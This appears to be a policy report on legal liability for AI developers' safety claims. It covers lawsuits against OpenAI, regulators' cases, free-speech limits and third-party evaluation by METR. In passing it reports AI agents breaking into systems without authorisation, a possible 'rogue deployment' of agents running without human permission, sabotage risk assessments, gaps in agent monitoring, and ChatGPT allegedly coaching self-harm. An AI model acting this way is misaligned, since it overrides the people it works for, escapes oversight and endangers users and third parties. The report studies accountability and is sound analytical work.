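OpenAI has so far answered the lawsuit through a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He said that since the attack, OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also said that the company had cooperated with the attorney general's office and would continue to, which conflicts with the state's account.

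The complaint of unequal treatment has some merit. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have. If the whole industry has trouble containing its agents, OpenAI can argue that it took the precautions anyone would have thought reasonable at the time. That argument is relevant to the nuisance claim but does little to rebut the charge of deception, because a company that says it has a problem under control can mislead the public even if its competitors have the same problem.

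OpenAI's openness after July is also an incomplete defence. It had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A judge may well consider that when setting a penalty, but a frank report in August can't change whether the earlier assurances were misleading when OpenAI made them.

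No court had ruled on the claims by late November, when the case began to draw wider comment. In his November 22 newsletter, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta repeated the claims but announced no new filing. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

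### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

On June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The complaint, which also names chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant, alleges that ChatGPT can harm its users and that OpenAI failed to make the dangers clear, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said OpenAI and Altman had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company.

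This case is mainly about a consumer product and the company's silence on its risks, but internal warnings could make it relevant to safety reports. If OpenAI's staff had test results showing that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves, and the company told families the product was safe, those results would be the best evidence that this claim was misleading.

Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, each in their own state's courts. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, the suits all allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. The states also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built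 protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

These eight suits challenge consumer marketing and product design. "Safe" is a vague word, and a court might call it puffery in an advertisement to software engineers. A parent deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot is more likely to take it as a factual assurance, and the company probably knows that. Because the cases are in eight different court systems, OpenAI could win on this point in one state and lose in another.

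| Lawsuit | Main target | Part played by statements about safety testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, November 2026 | OpenAI's conduct in testing its models, and its assurances about that conduct | Central to the deception allegations |
| Florida, June 2026 | Harm from ChatGPT and failure to warn about it | Indirect, through alleged internal and outside warnings |
| Eight states, October 2026 | Marketing and design of ChatGPT | Indirect, if test results contradict the marketing |

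Federal regulators have moved more slowly. In July 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information, which The Washington Post published. The agency was investigating whether OpenAI had harmed people through false statements by ChatGPT or through poor data security. It also asked for any research on how well consumers understood the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. Such research would show whether a disclaimer works.

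In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions and how they tell users and parents about the risks. The orders are part of a study and don't accuse the companies of breaking the law, but the FTC can use the answers to open a case.

### Two figures that regulators could check

The accusations against OpenAI will take years to resolve, partly because the parties will argue about what the assurances meant. Regulators have resolved cases much faster when companies advertised a specific number.

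Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning that the system almost never invented something that could endanger a patient. The Texas attorney general investigated and concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. In September 2024, the company settled under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that its figure was correct and paid no penalty.

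The claim was enforceable because it implied a test of a certain size. By the formula given earlier for a series of attempts without a failure, Pieces would have needed people with medical training to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident of a rate below 1 in 100,000. An investigator can ask to see records of those checks, and a company that has checked only 5,000 summaries doesn't have the evidence, however good its system is.

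The number also didn't specify what counted as "severe", and a company can lower its rate by narrowing that definition. The settlement required Pieces, if it advertises such figures, either to explain what they mean and how it calculated them or to have an independent auditor confirm them. Many of the system cards described earlier would fail the requirement to explain their figures, though no system card would have to change much to meet it.

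The FTC brought a case against Workado, an Arizona company that advertised a tool as 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. Independent testing found that the tool was right 53% of the time on general writing, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin.

Workado may not have invented its figure. According to the FTC, its tool worked well only on academic writing, but the company had told customers it had trained the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts. A developer would make the same error by reporting a model's failure rate in English as its overall rate. Under an order that became final in August 2025, Workado may make claims about the tool's accuracy only if it has reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence and notify customers.

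Neither company paid anything, so these cases don't prove that the law deters misleading numbers. They do show that a regulator can finish such a case without access to the company's models or a theory of what its executives intended. A claim of "strict control" would be harder to challenge this way, because no independent laboratory could measure it and report a figure such as 53%.

A regulator can also catch an omission if someone else has a record of the event. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the collision to the federal road safety agency but left out the dragging, which had been captured on video. In November 2024, the company admitted submitting a false record to influence the agency's investigation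 and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. When an AI developer's agents misbehave on its own computers, the developer may have the only record, which would make an omission harder to catch.

### Claims by investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has punished companies for what it calls "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 in penalties. Delphia had falsely told investors that it fed its clients' data into a machine-learning system that picked investments.

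In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed almost all of the app's purchases. The prosecutors allege that the true rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand.

In all of these cases, the companies overstated what their technology could do. A safety report can mislead in the opposite direction, by understating the harm a model can do. Investors could lose money in both situations. If a developer plays down a dangerous ability and the government then halts sales of the model, the developer's shares will probably fall.

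The closest example of investors suing over the safety of an AI product is a case against Tesla. The investors alleged that the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had exaggerated the abilities and safety of its driver-assistance system. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the suit in September 2024 because the investors had not adequately shown that the statements were false. Under the main securities fraud rule, they would also have had to prove scienter, meaning that the defendants misled them knowingly or recklessly. Falsity and scienter are both hard for outsiders to show when they haven't seen the company's test data.

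### What changes when a developer sells shares to the public

A public offering removes several of these burdens. Anthropic has filed an S-1 in which it says it expects AI to double the pace of its research. Once such a registration statement takes effect, section 11 of the Securities Act makes the company liable for any material false statement in it and for omitting material facts needed to keep it from being misleading. Investors don't have to prove that anyone acted knowingly or carelessly, and they normally don't have to show that they read the document.

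| | Fraud claim under Rule 10b-5(b) | Claim under section 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements covered | Any public statement connected with trading in the shares | Statements in the registration statement |
| State of mind | Knowledge or recklessness | None for the company |
| Who can sue | People who bought or sold shares | People who can trace their shares to that registration statement |
| Others who may be liable | People who made the statement | Directors, the executives who signed, and the banks selling the shares |

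The directors and banks can escape liability by proving that they reasonably investigated the statements, but the company can't. The banks therefore have a reason to ask for the evidence behind a safety claim before the sale, which most readers of a system card can't do.

The damages are also much larger than the penalties under the AI laws, such as SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $100 each, and the price has fallen to $70 when investors sue over a misleading sentence about its safety tests. They could claim up to $30 a share, or $3 billion in all, although the company could reduce that by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

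Promises about the future are also legally riskier in these documents. American law usually protects companies from investors' lawsuits over forecasts and plans if the companies clearly warn that things may turn out differently, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection. A developer that writes "we will keep equally robust safeguards on future models" in its S-1 therefore has less protection than if it wrote the same sentence in a later annual report. Courts may still consider its warnings when deciding whether the sentence misled anyone.

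Warnings can also mislead if they present something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet. The company had discovered a security failure in its social network but continued to describe such failures as something that might happen. An AI developer would mislead investors in the same way if it said its agents "could" gain unauthorised access to other systems when it knew they already had.

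Section 11 covers a system card only if the company makes it part of the registration statement. Otherwise, misleading sentences in the card are subject to the fraud rule, under which liability is harder to prove. Copying such a sentence into the S-1 would expose the company to Section 11 liability even if everyone who worked on the filing believed the sentence was true.

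## Does liability for statements conflict with free speech and candour?

A developer can lower its legal risk by checking its safety claims more carefully or by making fewer of them. If liability mostly leads developers to make fewer claims, the public will know less about AI models. American free-speech law limits both a state's power to punish misleading statements and its power to make companies publish information.

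### Why sellers get less protection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution generally stops the government from punishing people for what they say about public affairs, even when they get some facts wrong. Courts tolerate errors in political debate because people would keep quiet if they feared a lawsuit over every mistake. Commercial speech, which at its core means speech proposing a sale, gets much less protection. A state can ban it if it is false or actually misleading. If it is only potentially misleading, the state can't ban it if a disclaimer would solve the problem.

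The U.S. Supreme Court has given three reasons for this difference. Sellers can check claims about their own products more easily than a newspaper can check a story. Sellers also need to advertise to make money, so regulation is unlikely to silence them. And a government that can regulate sales to protect buyers can also regulate the claims that go with those sales.

These reasons fit some safety claims better than others. A developer can check a virology score against its own logs, but it can't fully confirm that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The argument about advertising is weaker still, because a developer has to tell customers what its model can do but could sell the same model without publishing any virology scores.

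### Nike's factories

The most relevant case is the California Supreme Court's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), which involved the same Unfair Competition Law that California is now using against OpenAI. From 1996, news reports carried accusations that Nike's contractors in Asia underpaid their workers and exposed them to abuse and toxic chemicals. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said the workers were protected from physical and sexual abuse and earned, on average, double the local minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued on behalf of the public, alleging that these and other statements were false or misleading.

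Two lower courts dismissed the case because they considered Nike's statements part of a public debate. The California Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to three. The majority looked at the speaker, the intended audience and the content. Nike was a business trying to reach customers directly and through the press, and it was making factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales. The majority therefore classed the statements as commercial speech, although most of them were not advertisements.

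Nike did not gain protection for false statements by responding to critics. The majority cited an earlier case in which a federal court let the FTC act against an egg producers' association for denying that there was scientific evidence linking eggs to heart disease, even though the association was defending its product in a public controversy. Nike's opinions on globalisation kept full protection, but that protection did not extend to any false statements about its factories in the same letter.

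Justice Ming Chin objected in dissent that the ruling handicapped one side of an important debate. Nike's critics could call its factories sweatshops with full constitutional protection, while Nike risked a lawsuit over any factual error in its reply. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex has the same imbalance. If the Midas Project had got a damaging fact wrong, OpenAI would probably have to prove that the group knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth to win a defamation suit, but OpenAI could break consumer law with an honest mistake in its reply. The majority answered Chin that a company can verify facts about its own business more easily than others can. That is at least as true of AI developers, which hold the test logs.

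No court decided whether Nike's statements were false. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 2003 without ruling on it, as the Cato Institute recounts, and Nike then settled for $1.5 million. California voters later barred such lawsuits by people who, like Kasky, had lost nothing themselves, though public prosecutors can still sue.

### Scientific conclusions

A federal appeals court in New York gave companies more protection in ONY v. Cornerstone (2013). ONY and Chiesi made competing drugs for premature babies' lungs. In 2011, a medical journal published a Chiesi-sponsored study that concluded that fewer babies died when treated with Chiesi's drug. Cornerstone, which marketed the drug, used the findings to promote it. ONY sued for false advertising, arguing among other things that the authors had left out data on hospital stays that pointed to a different explanation.

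The judges ruled against ONY, holding that "scientific conclusions about unsettled matters of scientific debate" can't be grounds for damages of this kind (Tushnet, 2013, *Ony, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc*). They accepted that such conclusions are in principle true or false, but treated them as closer to opinion because scientists keep revising them, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. They explained that in these disputes "the scientific public sits as the jury" (MM+M, 2013). Companies can also distribute excerpts from an article if the excerpts don't mislead readers about its conclusions.

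The authors' conduct mattered too. ONY had not accused them of inventing data, and they had disclosed their methods, the weaknesses of those methods and their financial ties.

An AI developer would find it harder to claim this protection, because it often withholds what other scientists would need to assess its claims. Other doctors could run their own trials of the two lung drugs, but outside scientists can't judge Anthropic's 33 private questions on biological weapons. The protection would be harder still to claim for a launch post that repeated a card's "low risk" conclusion without its stated doubts, because the post would mislead readers about the card. Harkonen's press release on Actimmune differed from the later journal article in much the same way.

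A system card therefore doesn't fall wholly under either case:

| Part of the card | Closest comparison | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured results, such as a virology score | Nike's wage figures | Commercial speech, which a state can punish if misleading |
| Claims about procedures and compliance | Nike's claims that its factories followed local law | Commercial speech, if specific enough to be a factual claim |
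| Conclusions that a model lacks a dangerous ability | The study in ONY | Closer to opinion if the developer discloses its methods and their weaknesses |
| Views on how governments should regulate AI | Nike's views on globalisation | Full protection |

Under the Nike ruling, a card's audience includes reporters and reviewers who influence customers, and a secondary aim of influencing lawmakers doesn't make a statement noncommercial. This would weaken a developer's argument that it writes the whole card for researchers and regulators. The argument would be stronger for a report on a model that the company uses only internally.

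California's SB 53 bans any materially false or misleading statement by a large AI developer about catastrophic risk from its models. The ban could cover an executive's essay on whether governments should fear those models. A court might treat the essay as political speech and refuse to let the state punish an honest but unreasonable mistake in it.

### Forcing companies to speak

A ban on misleading statements leaves a company free to say nothing, so SB 53 also requires developers to publish information. Courts use three tests for laws that compel speech. Under strict scrutiny, which applies to most noncommercial speech, a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and states usually lose. Under intermediate scrutiny, which is normal for commercial speech, a law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test applies to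 factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures, which only have to be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a transparency law can conflict with free speech. California required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech and misinformation. The judges accepted that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech. But they considered a company's definition of hate speech an opinion on a political controversy, so they applied strict scrutiny and ordered a preliminary injunction. They suggested that California could instead have required companies to disclose whether they moderated such content, without having to define it, but didn't decide whether that would be constitutional.

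On November 9, 2026, the same court ruled on disclosures even closer to those in a system card. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the judges let California require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts about the business. But they found that the state probably can't make companies report their climate-related financial risks, because that requires predictive and subjective judgments. They also ruled against requiring companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions.

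By this reasoning, a state could probably require a developer to publish its test scores. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments that SB 53 requires are more vulnerable to challenge, because they involve predictions and judgment. California could answer that a developer is assessing its own product, by its own methods, for potential buyers. But the judges in X Corp. gave little weight to a similar argument, that companies had to report only their existing policies.

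The leading free-speech challenge to an AI transparency law is a suit by the AI company xAI over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the decision. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He applied intermediate scrutiny and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but not a likelihood.

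The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, and the judges appeared sceptical of the company's case (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the reporting duties in SB 53 and in the New York and Illinois laws.

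In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compares the summaries required by AB 2013 to ingredient labels and asks for the most lenient test. Under that test, a required disclosure doesn't count as factual if it is literally true but misleading, so a state can't use the test to force a company to publish a half-truth. The group argues that AB 2013 avoids this problem because developers write their own summaries and can add any explanation they like.

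### Will developers say less?

Even a constitutional law can do harm if companies respond by saying less. An executive could break SB 53 by giving a journalist a careless answer about biological weapons, but not by declining to answer. Lawyers can replace a failure rate in a system card with the word "robust". Staff may also stop writing down their doubts if internal messages could later become evidence against the company.

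A company that publishes more gives its accusers more evidence. NPR reports that California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures and mentions incidents that the company had started to reveal voluntarily. Other developers with similar incidents may conclude that they should reveal less. OpenAI's openness is disputed, however, since the state also accuses it of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

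California isn't suing OpenAI for disclosing the incidents, however. If OpenAI had never given the assurances that the state calls misleading, it could have made the same disclosures with little risk of a deception claim, though the nuisance claim would remain. Liability can therefore discourage developers both from giving assurances and from disclosing incidents. The public loses much more when a developer stops reporting incidents than when it drops an assurance it can't support.

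The majority in Nike's case predicted that the ruling was unlikely to deter the company from speaking truthfully about its factories. Nike then decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002, and blamed the ruling. In 2005, with the lawsuit over but the ruling still in force, it published a new report and a list of more than 700 factories that made its products.

### Evidence from investors' lawsuits and hospitals

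Researchers have studied this question most closely in securities law, where companies choose whether to publish profit forecasts and investors can sue over misleading ones. *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined 827 class actions over companies' disclosures. After being sued, the companies gave investors less information, and the study found no evidence that the information got better. Companies that get sued are often in trouble, though, which may itself make them say less.

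Changes in the law provide a better test because they affect many companies at once. In 1995, Congress gave companies more protection from lawsuits over forecasts. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that more companies then issued forecasts, with larger increases among those at greater risk of a lawsuit. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that companies also disclosed more after their states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf.

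But Houston and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied three other legal changes and found the opposite. Companies issued more forecasts when their risk of being sued rose and fewer when it fell, and the effect came mainly from forecasts of bad news.

Liability may encourage disclosure when silence is also risky, which would explain most of these results. A company that hides bad news lets more investors buy at an inflated price, which increases the damages it may owe, so it has a reason to speak early. But in a lawsuit accusing directors of mismanagement, a detailed disclosure may only help the plaintiffs. If this is right, SB 53's bans alone would reduce developers' voluntary assurances without producing many more admissions, because the bans don't punish silence. However, these studies are about financial forecasts, and they mostly count disclosures instead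 of measuring how honest they are.

There is some evidence from hospitals that admitting mistakes needn't lead to more compensation claims. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time. The hospitals also controlled the compensation offers, whereas an AI developer can't settle with the whole public.

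### Making admissions less costly

Mandatory publication is the best answer to the worry that liability will make developers say less, because a developer can't reduce its legal risk by leaving out a result that the law requires it to publish. SB 53 requires only summaries, so developers can still omit some results. If courts struck down its reporting duties but kept its bans on false or misleading statements, developers would have more reason to say nothing than they do now.

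The law's exception for honest and reasonable statements also helps careful developers. But they can still face an investigation, legal fees or bad publicity, and the exception doesn't apply under the Unfair Competition Law.

Regulators could also give credit for prompt correction. OpenAI corrected its HealthBench scores for Astra in a public change log, and punishing the company for doing so would encourage developers to leave errors uncorrected. California's rules of evidence already work similarly, in that they generally bar a plaintiff from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence. This rule protects a developer that adds better monitoring, but not necessarily one that publishes a frank report on why the old monitoring failed.

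The credit has to be large if outsiders rarely discover the truth. Suppose a developer realises that an old safety claim was misleading, and the full penalty is *P*. If it stays silent, someone finds out with probability *q*, so its expected penalty is *qP*. If it corrects the claim, the state certainly finds out but reduces the penalty by a fraction *d*, leaving (1 − *d*)*P*. Leaving aside its reputation, the developer saves money by correcting the claim only if:

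*d* > 1 − *q*

With a 10% chance of discovery, the state would have to cut the penalty by more than 90%. A cut of just over 50% would be enough if the state charged five times the normal penalty for concealment, or if it raised the chance of discovery to 50% without increasing that penalty.

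## Who can check a published claim against the underlying results?

Whether anyone discovers a misleading safety claim depends mainly on what outsiders can see. Anyone can read a system card, and most people can try a model once it is on sale. A few organisations test models before release or read internal records, but only on terms the developer accepts. Governments can demand records, and since August 2026 several have demanded them from OpenAI or Anthropic.

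### What each kind of access can show

Developers make claims about measured results, safety conclusions, procedures, compliance with their own frameworks, and future conduct. An outsider's level of access determines how many of these claims they can test.

| What the checker sees | Claims the checker can test | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the published report | Promises to publish something; some compliance claims, by comparing the report with the framework; whether a conclusion follows from the printed results | Whether the results are correct and complete |
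| The released model | Measured results on public tests; conclusions that the model lacks an ability | Results from private tests or from versions without safeguards |
| The model before release | The same claims, but in time to affect the release and sometimes with safeguards removed | How the developer ran its own tests |
| Transcripts and internal data | Measured results in full, procedures and most compliance claims | Anything the developer didn't record or doesn't hand over |
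| The staff | Whether procedures worked as described, what the company believed, and whether it meant to keep its promises | What staff don't know or won't tell |

In the invented bomb-making test, the developer left out the 36% failure rate in languages other than English. Someone with only the system card could notice the words "in English" and wonder about other languages. Someone with the released model could make 20 requests in French and Hindi, and would expect about seven usable answers if that model behaved like the tested one. Getting those answers would show that the sentence misleads readers, but not that the developer had the bad results when it wrote it. The test logs would show that, and the staff could say who decided to leave the results out.

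Outsiders can test a released model without the developer's cooperation, as Epoch AI did when it published a much lower mathematics score for o3 than OpenAI had announced. The testing group METR, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, marks its evaluations of several Chinese models "No company involvement" and most of the others "Partnership". But nobody can use a public model to repeat a biology test that the developer ran on a version without refusals. Testers who keep asking for dangerous information may also lose their accounts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want policymakers and developers to protect people who do such research in good faith.

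### The terms of outside testing

The developer decides whether to allow deeper access, and the terms vary a good deal even for one evaluator. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. METR's Lucas Sato later listed the deletions: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report METR had sent OpenAI six days before publishing. Sato wrote that none of the deletions affected METR's conclusions.

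METR had more freedom in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed risks between mid-February and mid-March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before answering). The companies also explained how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very robust against countermeasures.

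The four companies had no right to approve that report, and METR sent them a draft only a week before publication. But they could redact or anonymise their private information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have left the pilot without METR disclosing it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company withdrew after a bad result, which is the same problem that unpublished drug trials cause.

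METR writes that its dependence on good relations with developers affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a customer choosing between two developers would have wanted those comparisons.

In October 2026, METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, and OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring.

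Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. Both are taxpayer-funded and rely largely on voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits them with work on dangerous abilities and biological safeguards that led to "concrete improvements" in its systems. The terms of their agreements are much less public than METR's. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, so readers often don't know how long the testers had or what the company could remove. Developers also publish some findings in their own system cards, as OpenAI did with US government testers' work on GPT-5.3-Codex, and choose how prominently to present them.

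Deeper access carries risks. After incidents in tests run by outside evaluators, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of such tests and how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The company has good reason to be careful, since a model with internet access and no safeguards could attack someone. But testers may need internet access or weaker safeguards to find out what a model can do, and the developer whose claims they are checking decides whether to grant them.

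### One conclusion confirmed, one sentence corrected

In 2025, Anthropic published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of catastrophic sabotage, in which the models would secretly work against the company or its users. METR (2025) reviewed the argument and agreed. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious, though METR considered this unlikely. METR had also seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the public version, so it could judge the redactions, which ordinary readers could not. It found them justified on balance and accurately marked.

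A review published in May 2026 was less favorable to Anthropic. The company had argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of the relevant tests were no longer informative because the model did so well on them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" believed it met the threshold.

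The model's system card had already disclosed that five of the 16 participants first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds. But in private correspondence with METR, it disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called the published sentence "not accurate" and proposed saying that one participant hadn't directly answered and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

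That correction is small, but METR also found larger weaknesses in the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all fifteen employees could have thought the chance was 40% and still counted as evidence of very low risk. They could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. Anthropic also followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. If some of the other eleven had misunderstood the question and understated the risk, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but METR saw only summaries of those conversations.

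METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Someone who judged Anthropic only by whether its conclusion was correct would have missed the weakness of its evidence.

The review took about two months, from March 6, when Anthropic shared its supporting material, to publication on May 8. Their nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information or veto the whole review, although METR was free to say publicly that it was conducting one. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, not a general veto. It published two versions of the review, one assessing Anthropic's report as it stood and one assuming the company would correct the sentence, and METR (2026) recommended that people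 read the first. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither version applied to it.

### What evaluators leave out of their own reports

Evaluation reports, including those by outside reviewers, often omit details that these reviewers ask developers to provide. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports published between 2023 and 2025 by developers, METR, Apollo Research and government institutes. It scored each report 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine subjects, according to how fully the report covered it.

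| Subject | Average score out of 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

The reports scored lowest on the facts readers need to judge an evaluator's independence. Only 3 of the 20 gave details of the evaluators' selection, contracts or conflicts of interest, and even these mostly described the people hired for comparison with the model. Seven specified the evaluators' access, computing power or time. Four reports stated whether they had been peer reviewed or similarly checked, and none stated when its findings would become out of date.

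Independent evaluators did no better on this point. All three METR reports in the sample scored zero for selection, payment and conflicts. So did two reports by the British and American institutes, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, although their average scores were among the highest. METR's 2026 reviews include much of the missing information, so its practice, at least, has improved. The study measured how much the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were, and its three-point scale is crude.

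Rules on reporting have the same gap. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies. They found that 8 required or recommended disclosing how evaluators were chosen and paid, and only 2 called for disclosing what access and resources evaluators had. OpenAI now wants outside assessments to state which system was tested, what tools it had, which elicitation methods were used, what resources were available and how the evaluators checked the results. Readers would learn a lot about the test from these details, but not who paid for it or who could have blocked publication.

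### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

A financially independent evaluator can still need the developer's permission to publish, and an auditor paid by the developer can have a duty to report unfavorable findings.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | Who may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | METR's donors | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR, unless Anthropic vetoed it |
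| METR's pilot with four companies | METR's donors | The companies and METR, by agreement | METR, after redactions |
| UK and US government testing | Taxpayers | Developers and institutes, by agreement | Terms mostly not public |
| Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report |

METR relies mainly on donations and does not accept payment from AI companies or gifts from employees of leading developers, but it does use large amounts of free computing credit from developers. It also receives support from the UK AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on AI models. METR would not go bankrupt if it offended Anthropic, but it could lose the access that much of its work depends on. A government institute has the same problem if it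 can't compel a developer to cooperate.

A developer that can choose the evaluator, date and subject of an outside assessment can submit only its strongest claims for review, even if every evaluator is honest. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says its members arrange such assessments "where appropriate".

The right to publish probably matters most for accountability to the public. An evaluator that finds a serious problem and can't reveal it may still persuade the developer to fix it, but customers will go on believing the original claim. Payment has a slower effect, because an auditor that wants to be rehired next year may become less demanding. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum's members. An evaluator's income would then depend less on satisfying the company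 it evaluates, though the industry would still be paying.

### Audits with different levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues, from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and many other organisations, propose a more formal system of audits. They define an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims by an outsider with deep access to private information. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models and makes decisions, and would choose their own tests instead of only confirming the developer's.

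They also want each audit to carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence it deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the starting point for all advanced models. Level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, requires more private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation. At Level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4, so they recommend research and trials.

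Assurance levels are useful because the word "audited" can mislead readers. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with employees. These were enough to correct a sentence, but a company trying to deceive METR could have falsified them. Readers who knew the assurance level would know whether the auditors had tried to rule this out.

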